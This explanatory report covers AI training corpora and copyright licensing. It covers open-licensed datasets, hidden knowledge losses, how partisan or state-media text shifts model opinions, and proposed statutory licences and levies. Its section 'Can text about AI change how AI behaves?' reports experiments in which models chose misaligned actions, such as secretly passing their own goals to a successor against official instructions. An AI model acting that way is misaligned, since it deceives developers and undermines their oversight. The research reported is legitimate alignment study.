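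Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, old books, computer code and question-and-answer forums. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size with the same amount of training on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on academic knowledge and programming. It did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict what happens next in an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests whether it knows how to do a practical task. People who write about hobbies such as fishing or knitting seldom attach an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs and tutorials or about hobbies and sports, and that such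 text matters a lot for HellaSwag.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, found a similar pattern in a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B (79.9%). But on choosing the sensible ending to a short story from two options, it scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while Gemma scored 59.4%.

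On this evidence, the largest gap is in the quantity of text. Comma did worse than Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, on most tests, but Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Langlais and colleagues say their corpus is large enough only for small models, although they think a lot of open text remains uncollected.

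*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile, and reports similar results. TinyComma did better than other open models of its size, but not as well as models the paper calls "risky" because they might reproduce copyrighted text.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the most extreme case, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its "modern twin" has the same design and used the same amount of computation, but was trained on the web corpus FineWeb. The two perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie does worse on tests of knowledge. About half of its overall deficit disappears without the questions that would have made no sense in 1930. A model can evidently learn to read and write from a very unusual corpus, but its knowledge depends much more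 on what that corpus covers.

Levine and colleagues also found that, given the same computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of scanned pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A small-language publisher that licenses badly scanned old newspapers may therefore contribute much less than its word count suggests.

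### Why an average score can hide a loss

Common facts survive refusals because they have many sources. If each source refuses independently with probability r, a fact that appears in k sources disappears from the corpus with probability r^k.

| Sources that report the fact | Chance of losing it if 8% refuse | Chance of losing it if half refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 12.5% |
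| 10 | practically zero | 0.1% |

Even if many rights holders refused to license their text, the corpus would almost certainly still include the result of a national election, but it might lose the result of a school board election. Rare facts are at greater risk than the table suggests, for two reasons. Refusals are less independent than the table assumes, because one owner may control all three local papers. A fact can also stay in the corpus but appear too rarely for the model to learn it.

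Most tests would not detect the loss. A test might have 990 questions about widely reported facts and 10 about one county. With the county's newspaper in the corpus, a model might answer 80% of the common questions and 60% of the county questions correctly, for an overall score of 79.8%. Without the newspaper, it might still answer 80% of the common questions but only 10% of the county questions, for an overall score of 79.3%. The model would have lost most of its knowledge of the county, but its overall score would have fallen by only half a point, about as much as it might vary between two identical training runs.

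Even this imaginary test is unusually generous, since standard tests contain no questions about most counties or trades. They draw on school exams, encyclopedia articles and everyday situations, mostly in English. A model could lose the ability to explain how to repair a particular make of loom without scoring lower on any of the ten tests that Fan and colleagues averaged. To detect such losses, researchers have to write questions from the missing text, as Fan and colleagues did with the New York Times.

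### Do the results apply to leading models?

All the models that researchers have trained with and without particular text are much smaller than today's leading systems. The commercial models in Jia and Nagaraj's study were larger but are now several generations old.

Tests on small models probably understate how many specific facts are lost when text is left out, because small models retain few of those facts even when the text is included. On the New York Times questions, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 24.4%, no better than guessing, while one 14 times its size scored 36.4% and GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Similarly, in the Books3 results, the larger Llama model benefited from the pirated books and the smaller one didn't.

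For general ability, leading developers are more likely than academic researchers to have a substitute for any one owner's work, because they have far more text. The Norwegian experiment supports this, because the benefit of copyrighted text nearly vanished in the models that started from Mistral. A leading developer that lost one large news group's text would probably see no change in its standard test scores. Losing all unlicensed text would be very different, and no experiment at that scale has tested it.

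### Can retrieval fill the gaps?

Retrieval works very well if the system has the right document. Fan and colleagues gave their New York Times questions to DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. It answered 91.7% correctly from memory and 99.0% when given the relevant article, which eliminated nearly nine in ten of its mistakes. The test favors the model, though, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions itself. The high score from memory also doesn't prove that it trained on the articles, since other sites may have reported the same facts.

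A real chatbot must first find the article. In CORRECTIV's groundwater investigation, chatbots failed to do this until the researchers gave them the web address. An owner who refuses training may also refuse retrieval, and chatbots can't find an archive that nobody has scanned. Even when the article is available, a model that has learned a plausible but wrong account of a local dispute may answer without searching.

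Retrieval also can't replace learning a language. A chatbot can fetch a council's minutes in Welsh, but it must have trained on enough Welsh to understand them. The Norwegian results suggest that withholding text can affect this ability too. In the reading comprehension tests, which supply the passage, the models trained with copyrighted text ranked above their counterparts without it, whether they were trained from scratch or built on Mistral.

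## Does the choice of text change a model's opinions and values?

Leaving text out of a corpus can keep a model from learning some facts, and it could also change the model's opinions. The word "opinions" covers three things here. A model may be able to describe a view, for example by explaining why some farmers oppose a carbon tax. It may express a view by default when a user asks whether the tax is a good idea. And it may act on a view when a company uses it to choose suppliers or delete offensive comments. A model that does one of these doesn't necessarily do the others.

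Pretraining could influence how well a model describes a view, which view it expresses by default, and how it behaves. To describe a view well, a model needs enough text by people who hold it, even if they wrote only a small part of the corpus. Its default view depends more on how common each view is in the corpus, because the model learns to continue a text as similar texts usually continue. If nine in ten articles about a tax support it, a model fresh from pretraining will probably support it more often than not. The model's behavior may depend on descriptions in the corpus of how someone in its position behaves.

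Post-training then teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant. The developer can train it to replace a default opinion with a neutral answer, or leave the opinion in place by including no examples on the subject. A model may still be able to describe views it no longer expresses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already represent five kinds of moral concern separately after pretraining, and that post-training changed how strongly they did so.

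### Extra training on partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports an early experiment by Feng, Park and colleagues. They gave two small models extra pretraining on six collections of text, three from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and three from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They then used a questionnaire of 62 political statements to score each model from −10 to 10 on social and economic issues.

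Training on left-wing Reddit forums caused the largest change, moving the model RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were small. On average, forum text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to either extreme.

Feng and colleagues also tested the models' behavior by turning versions of RoBERTa into hate speech detectors. The version trained on left-wing forums scored 89.8% on hate speech against Black people and 85.1% on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-wing forums scored 88.0% and 86.9%. Their overall scores were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have missed the difference.

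RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so these results are weak evidence about chatbots. Critics also say the questionnaire's statements are vague and its scoring favours libertarian answers.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to questions from 15 Pew Research Center opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Post-training based on human feedback, which only some of the models had undergone, moved the answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and higher-income Americans. But the researchers didn't vary the pretraining text, so the study can't show how much that text contributed to the mismatch.

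### Do models share their corpus's politics?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from the training corpora of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus. The ratio of left to right ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining text. In the two post-training collections they examined, both for OLMo 3, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

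They then compared the positions in each corpus with its model's answers on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already had a correlation of about 0.9 before post-training, which suggests that its political direction came from pretraining.

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the corpora's political positions also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. So a model's answers would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training corpus. The comparison also covers only eight policy areas, so a few unusual results could change the correlation between models and corpora a lot. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation.

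The similarity between the corpora matters for licensing. Their developers chose and filtered text in different ways, yet the political direction stayed the same. Neither adding a few newspapers to such a corpus nor partisan differences in who blocks AI crawlers seems likely to reverse that direction.

### State media in the corpus

A government can influence more of the text on a subject than any one publisher can. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied this in China, where the ruling party's Publicity Department writes scripts that many newspapers print. They found wording from scripted or state-approved articles in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus based on Common Crawl, or about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was close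 to 24%.

To test the effect, the researchers gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three then had ordinary post-training in English. Only 6,400 scripted articles, about four months' output for a newspaper that prints 50 a day, were enough to make the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

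When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, while the version trained on the same number of web pages still called it an autocracy. This is good evidence that the content of the articles mattered, and that the change could survive post-training in another language. The effect was weaker when the questions were in languages that share few written characters with Chinese.

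Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the two languages about equally often. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

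The commercial results have other possible explanations. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even without government direction. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also notes that a model's home region influences its moderation rules as well as its training text, and that outsiders can't easily separate their effects. The Llama experiment avoids these problems, but only by feeding a small model one kind of text at the end of its training.

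Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text in consistent wording and the corpus has little other text in that language. State media are well placed to do this because their articles often have no paywall and are copied by other websites. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. If independent newspapers in the same language charge for training and nobody pays, the government's version will make up more of the remaining text. A licence with those newspapers could therefore matter more than another licence for American news. The problem may extend well beyond China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora.

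### Can text about AI change how AI behaves?

The best experiments on how training text affects a model's behavior use text about AI. Training corpora contain many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to play an AI assistant might imitate those systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and two of them also received synthetic documents about AI, amounting to roughly 1% of the total.

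The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want). For example, an AI might have to choose between giving its successor the goals in its official instructions and secretly passing on its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Situations that the synthetic documents covered | Other situations |
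|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than removing the existing discussion of AI, and the effect extended to situations the stories didn't cover. It also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with those stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

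Timing mattered more than quantity. The researchers gave another model only 500 million tokens of these stories, within the last billion tokens before post-training. The stories made up less than 0.1% of its training text, but its misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% of the model that had seen about ten times as many story tokens throughout training.

An archive of 500 million tokens wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each situation in the first column, all with the same lesson, whereas a newspaper archive covers many subjects and contains conflicting opinions. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long real task. After post-training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI unexpectedly chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on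 ordinary text.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) found that such effects can be fragile. They invented a shipping office where an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who followed the charter.

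The researchers then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples instead showed a clerk choosing the cheaper crew against the charter, this fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before.

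These two studies can be reconciled by comparing their training examples. Most of the safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training concerned dangerous requests from users and seldom touched on the choices in the test, whereas the 164 shipping office examples directly contradicted the earlier text. Pretraining may therefore have its most lasting influence on matters that post-training doesn't address.

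Even there, the influence can be weak. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the example decisions, so the model could learn them only from the earlier documents. It followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without any text about the charter.

Findings from the leading companies are also mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that documents about an AI's principles improved its behaviour even after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results. OpenAI researchers found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained a model to reason.

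### The developer's choice of example answers

Post-training can also change opinions when nobody intends it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four models 550 questions during this stage, on 11 subjects such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The choice of fine-tuning examples made a large difference. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Almost all of this change happened in the first tenth of fine-tuning. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, instead raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political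 views.

The next stage, in which the model learns from people's or other models' preferences between answers, had little effect on the model's opinions. The preferred and rejected answers in standard collections usually differ in style rather than opinion. But when the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common training method shifted the model's opinions substantially.

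Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining text, so they can't say how much of its influence post-training erased. But their study makes post-training a serious alternative to any explanation of a model's values based on licensed archives. It also suggests that licensed text could have more influence as example answers in post-training than as part of a huge pretraining corpus. Chegg's expert answers to homework questions, which AI companies have already licensed, are closer to such examples than a newspaper's back issues are.

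Post-training may also reduce the range of people whose behaviour a model can imitate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models' choices matched human behaviour better before post-training in almost every case. The difference was small on average, though it grew with newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer could add many voices to the corpus and then lose some of that variety by training the model to answer in one voice.

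### Does copyright favour old prejudices?

Copyright could influence a model's values by making some text easier to use. Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that the risk of lawsuits pushes developers towards text that is easy to get and legally safe, even if it is biased. This includes old books whose copyright has expired. In the United States, most of these appeared before 1931, when far fewer women and members of minorities could get published.

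Another source is the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. A federal investigation made them public, and researchers have used them widely since. Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018) points out that the emails are hardly a neutral sample of human writing and that other researchers have used them to study gender bias. Levendowski also argued that copyright favours large companies, which can buy text or use what their customers write, and proposed fair use as the remedy, which would open up newer and more varied work.

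The leading developers didn't behave as this argument predicts, since they copied the web and in some cases pirated books. The argument better describes more cautious developers, such as those who train only on openly licensed text. Licensing could give them more text to choose from, but it has its own bias towards large publishers.

In *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to an early version of the argument, Fast Forward Labs found the legal analysis persuasive but thought the argument overstated the benefits. It saw no reason to expect recent textbooks to be less biased than Wikipedia, which anyone could already use. That is a fair point about individual sources, but it is less persuasive as a defence of training on old books alone, since text from 1900 doesn't contain the views of people born later.

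Models trained only on historical text can reproduce the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. When researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. One produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented alarming population figures. When the prompt was only "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a harmless birth notice. These are single examples, so they show that the models can produce such prejudice but not how often it would appear unprompted.

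*TimeCapsule* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on British writing from 1800 to 1875 kept the period's prejudices about empire and gender. It also argues that modern models imitate Victorians poorly because they copy the style but keep present-day assumptions. A training corpus can therefore limit which views a model describes convincingly, even when the developer asks for other views.

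Old text isn't a complete record of old opinions, either. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models can write from a particular time and social position, warns that the written record is a biased sample of the past. A model trained on that record may still be unable to answer as, say, an Indian historian of the 1920s would have.

These models are extreme cases, since a developer that used old books would normally add modern text and modern post-training. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to limit their example answers to words from historical documents so that post-training would keep the model in its period. Ordinary post-training would probably make it sound much more modern.

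Feng and colleagues found weaker evidence in modern models. Google's BERT and related models gave more socially conservative answers than OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers suggested this was because BERT had learned partly from books, which tend to be older than web text. But those books were mostly recent self-published fiction, so their age is a poor explanation. To test Levendowski's argument properly, researchers would need to train one modern model on text that is free to use and another on a broader corpus, give both the same post-training, and compare their opinions. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

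### How much could a licence change?

An ordinary licence is unlikely to change a model's opinions much. An archive of 5 billion tokens is about 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and much of what a national newspaper prints resembles text the developer already has. The developer also chooses the post-training examples, which can override what the model learned from the archive, so a publisher may sell its text without gaining any control over the model's opinions.

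Small changes in opinion are also hard to measure, because a model may agree with a statement in one wording and reject it in another. Ceron and colleagues therefore tested 72 versions of each statement, 30 times each. Even then, Pythia gave so many unusable answers that the correlation between its answers and its training corpus wasn't statistically significant. A questionnaire with one wording per question could easily show a change of opinion between two versions of a chatbot when none had occurred.

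But an archive's share of the corpus can understate its influence. A developer can give it a high sampling weight or save it for the end of pretraining. If the same 5 billion tokens go into the last 100 billion, they make up 5% of that stage. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text can have a large effect then, at least when it is consistent and closely related to the test. An archive may also dominate a narrow subject or a small language, as Chinese state media do on some political subjects. National surveys would probably not detect a change in a model's view of one region's separatist movement.

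No published study appears to have traced a change in a model's opinions, values or conduct to a licensing deal. Researchers have studied whether deals affect citations, and the Norwegian experiment with copyrighted books and newspapers measured language skills and knowledge, but neither tested whether a model came to agree with the publishers.

Axel Springer would be a natural case to study, because it publishes its editorial principles, which include support for a market economy and for Israel's right to exist. Comparing ChatGPT's answers in German before and after OpenAI received the company's archive would not isolate the archive's effect, because OpenAI changed many other things between versions, and a retrieved article could influence an answer even if the model was never trained on it. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the archive, then test both with retrieval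 turned off.

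## Could the law bring in writers who never sign a licence?

Voluntary licences can't cover most of the web, because most people who write online will never sign a contract or join a collecting society. Extended collective licences, statutory licences and levies don't require their signatures. Some proposed levies would also give developers permission to train, unlike a simple charge on AI companies.

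### Licensing outsiders' work

The Nordic countries began using extended collective licences in the 1960s, at first for broadcasting. A radio station that wanted to read poems on the air could sign one agreement with the authors' society, and the law applied its terms to poets who had never joined. Norway's National Library later used the same method to put copyrighted Norwegian books online for readers in Norway without tracing every author.

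The society and the user negotiate the price, and the society can decline to sell. Writers who are not members have a right to the same payment as members and can usually withdraw their work.

A society may license non-members' work only if it is representative enough. Danish law requires it to represent a substantial number of creators of the kind of work in question, though not necessarily a majority. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets member states create such licences, similarly requires the society to be "sufficiently representative".

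This test concerns the society's membership, so passing it doesn't make a corpus representative. Suppose 8,000 of a country's 20,000 non-fiction writers have joined the society, but only ten of the 400 who write in a minority language have. A ministry could reasonably approve the society for non-fiction as a whole. Developers could then use the work of all 400, but those writers would have almost no say in the price or in how the society divides the money. The ministry could avoid this by applying the test to each language separately.

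Outsiders also need to know that the licence exists. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The court held that authors' silence could count as consent only if the law ensured that each of them received notice. Article 12 later relaxed this for extended licences, so a society must publicise the licence but needn't contact every author.

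Wolters Kluwer's analysis describes an extended licence as potentially the most balanced compromise for AI training, because Article 12 covers uses for which individual permission is impractical. But a national licence is valid only in its own country, and it can't override the EU's text and data mining exception. If that exception covers training, developers can already use a blogger's work for free unless the blogger has opted out, so the licence does nothing for the silent writers it was supposed to help. It instead brings in bloggers who have already objected, because a society with an extended licence can sell the right to use their blogs unless they opt out a second time.

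Spain was the first EU country to try an extended licence designed for generative AI. The government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but didn't explain how this would apply to a model already trained on the work. Reliably removing one book's influence would require retraining the model without that book.

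The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) recommends leaving the market alone for now, and considering extended licences for particular kinds of work if voluntary deals prove unworkable. It prefers extended licences to compulsory ones because owners could still choose to license separately, and collecting societies could negotiate prices instead of having the law fix them.

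### The Google Books settlement

American authors and publishers once tried to create something similar through a lawsuit. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their copyright owners, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued the following year. Under the settlement the parties proposed in 2008 and amended in 2009, Google could sell access to out-of-print books unless the owners objected. It would pay at least $125 million up front and give 63% of its revenue from the books to a new registry to distribute to owners.

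The agreement would have covered every owner in the class who did not opt out, including those nobody could find. About 6,800 opted out. Readers and libraries would have gained access to millions of books that were hard to buy, and researchers could have analysed the scans by computer. American library associations saw the benefits but worried about what Google might charge for subscriptions.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books. Chin thought that Congress, rather than private companies and a court, should decide what happens to books whose owners can't be found. The settlement would also have given Google a near-monopoly over those books, since a competitor couldn't ask missing owners for the same rights. Many foreign authors objected. Chin suggested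 that an agreement covering only owners who opted in would avoid many of these problems, but it would have left out the missing owners.

The unclaimed money caused another dispute. The original settlement would have given some of it to registered owners, who would have gained if other owners were never found. The amended version reserved the money for finding owners and, eventually, for charities.

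Google kept scanning, and in 2013 Chin ruled that copying the books to build a search engine and show extracts was fair use. An appeals court agreed in 2015. Google could therefore index the whole collection without paying most of the authors, but readers still couldn't buy access to most of the out-of-print books.

Legislators could avoid the settlement's main legal problems by creating, by law, an extended licence that any developer could buy. But they would still have to decide what to do with unclaimed money.

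### An economic case for statutory licences

The most detailed argument for a statutory licence comes from *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. It used an economic model to compare a free exception for AI training, an exception with opt-outs, a licensing market and a statutory licence. The statutory licence produced the largest total benefit to society under most assumptions.

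In the model, the value of AI to its users depends on the stock of existing works and the flow of new ones:

A = σ^γ D_s μ^m, where μ is the smaller of D_f / (λD_s) and 1

D_s is the stock of works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. If γ is greater than 1, leaving out part of the stock reduces the value more than proportionally, because the remaining works are less representative. D_f is the flow of new works, and λ is the rate at which old ones go out of date, so μ is 1 when there are enough new works to replace the outdated ones. The exponent m measures how much users care about freshness.

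Suppose that γ = 2 and m = 0.5 (both invented values), that opt-outs remove 20% of the stock, and that creators produce only 81% of the new work needed to keep it fresh. The available stock contributes a factor of 0.64 (0.8²) and the flow a factor of 0.9 (√0.81), so AI has about 58% of its potential value. A free exception without opt-outs raises this to 90%. A statutory licence could raise it to 100% if the payments lead creators to make up the shortfall, but users then pay higher prices. In the model, the best royalty is the smallest one that eliminates the shortfall.

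Peukert's simulation gives these results, in billions of dollars a year:

| Regime | Total benefit to society | Creators' income after the cost of extra work | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Exception without opt-out | 79.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | 0 | 0 |

Creators have good reason to dislike the statutory licence in this table, which pays them about $2.2 billion but leaves them about $3 million after the cost of making the extra work. Users get most of the benefit, $96.7 billion compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. Peukert argues that copyright should encourage new work at the lowest cost to society, so paying creators more than they need to produce it mainly raises prices.

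Peukert calls the best royalty modest, but the simulation implies that AI companies would pay about half their revenue. Creators receive $2.2 billion and AI companies keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty is 49% of the $4.5 billion total. The rate is this high because the simulation assumes fierce competition, which leaves AI companies with little revenue compared with the benefit to users. If the industry earned $100 billion, the same $2.2 billion would be 2.2% of revenue. When administration is expensive or competition is weak, the best rate can fall to nearly zero. Peukert warns that the simulation's figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

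The case for paying anything depends on creators producing less when AI companies use their work for free. Peukert cites four studies of stock photo sites, which found that people uploaded roughly 20% fewer images after generative AI arrived or the sites made related policy changes. None of the studies could establish why. They also concern photographs, and newspapers or forums may respond differently.

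Peukert expects a European statutory licence to help keep European works, including those in local languages, in training corpora. The law could certainly make such works available, but the model's σ and D_f measure amounts of text, not who wrote it. A fund that paid only large publishers could produce the model's best result, as long as those publishers produced enough new work. The study therefore makes a better case for broad access than for any particular way of sharing the money.

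### India's mandatory licence

India has come closest to proposing such a law. In December 2025, a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published *One Nation One License One Payment*. It recommended that developers be allowed to train on every copyrighted work they have lawful access to, and that owners have no right to withhold their work.

Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems. The government would appoint a committee to set the rate, which courts could review. The money would go to a new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, which would pass it to one society for each class of works. Writers who weren't members could also claim a share, but only if they registered their works. Companies would start paying once they commercialised their models, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

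The committee rejected an exception with opt-outs. It argued that small creators might not know how to opt out or be able to detect violations, and that widespread opt-outs could make datasets less representative. The second argument is stronger now that researchers have found that accurate news outlets refuse much more often than inaccurate ones. A mandatory licence would bring the accurate outlets' freely available text back into datasets, but not their paywalled articles.

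Neither side had asked for this arrangement. Everyone the committee consulted from the content industry wanted voluntary licences, while most technology companies wanted an exception that would let them train on the work without paying. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented from the recommendation and called forced royalties a "tax on innovation", according to another report on LexisNexis.

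*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, objected that a company could avoid the charge by training its models outside India, where Indian copyright law doesn't apply, and still sell them to Indian customers. The centre also doubted that societies could check authorship and detect duplicate claims from millions of people. Even a large fund might pay each of them too little to matter.

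The centre had also pointed out that no Indian court had decided whether training infringes copyright, and that a company which isn't infringing doesn't need a licence. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim injunction against OpenAI and found, provisionally and on the facts of that case, that OpenAI's training was fair dealing. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge thought developing a language model would be economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. A single mandatory licence would avoid that problem, but the ruling gives companies less reason to accept one.

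The proposal has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, by February 2026, and officials expected to propose an amendment to the Copyright Act after that. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the second paper was still not ready.

### A levy on access to models

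Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, called in March 2026 for a European levy on companies that sell or operate AI models. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts his suggested rate at 1% to 1.5% of revenue. The money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector, and the companies would get protection from liability for training on web material. The levy would also apply to foreign companies, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Mistral has an interest in this plan because it would get legal certainty and its American competitors would pay the same rate.

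The think tank Open Future published a more detailed version, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, on 10 November 2026. Under this proposal, companies would pay a percentage of what they earn in the EU from supplying access to models trained on publicly available content. The charge would apply wherever the company was based and wherever it had trained the model. In return, owners could no longer opt out of having their publicly available content used for training.

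The system would not cover text behind a paywall or another access control, so developers would still need a licence for it. Owners could also continue to charge for retrieval, or live access, which accounts for most of the licences publishers now sell.

Most of the money would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to organisations that look after public content, including libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future hasn't decided how large the shares would be. It consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own.

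Suppose AI companies earned €20 billion a year in the EU from model access and paid 1.25% of that into the fund. The fund would receive €250 million a year. If 30% went to libraries and other stewards, they would get €75 million, and two million registered creators would share the other €175 million, an average of €87.50 each. The fund could pay for a lot of scanning, but few writers could live on their share.

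The three current designs can be compared on the same points.

| Design | Who may refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who is paid? | What text becomes usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National extended licence in the EU | any owner who opts out of the licence | the society and the developer | members, and outsiders whom the society can find | reserved works of the kind covered, in one country |
| India's mandatory licence | nobody, if the developer has lawful access | a committee appointed by the government | owners who register | all lawfully accessed works |
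| Open Future's levy | owners who restrict access to their text | EU law | creators and rightsholders through societies, plus stewards | all publicly available text |

### Who gets paid when everyone's text is open?

A law can let developers use a whole corpus while most of its writers receive nothing. Suppose a statutory licence covers text by five million people, and 50,000 of them register with a collecting society. A €50 million fund would pay each registered writer €1,000 and the other 4.95 million nothing. Registration is easiest for people with publishers or agents, so the money would probably go mainly to professional writers.

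India's plan includes non-members, but Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that it would pay only registered rightsholders and give nothing for the wider body of shared information that models also depend on. Wikipedia's volunteers, for instance, release their work under a free licence and have no society to collect for them. Open Future's share for stewards could support Wikipedia as an organisation, though it wouldn't pay individual editors.

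A contract can also set up a levy-like fund that pays only organised owners. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, avoid using copyrighted text without permission. The news publishers that supplied articles were not paid in advance but will share half of the model's licence revenue. According to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of that money. The post's author, who supports a levy, doubts that the model will earn much because it has performed poorly on benchmarks so far. A compulsory levy would instead draw on the income of the companies that earn the most.

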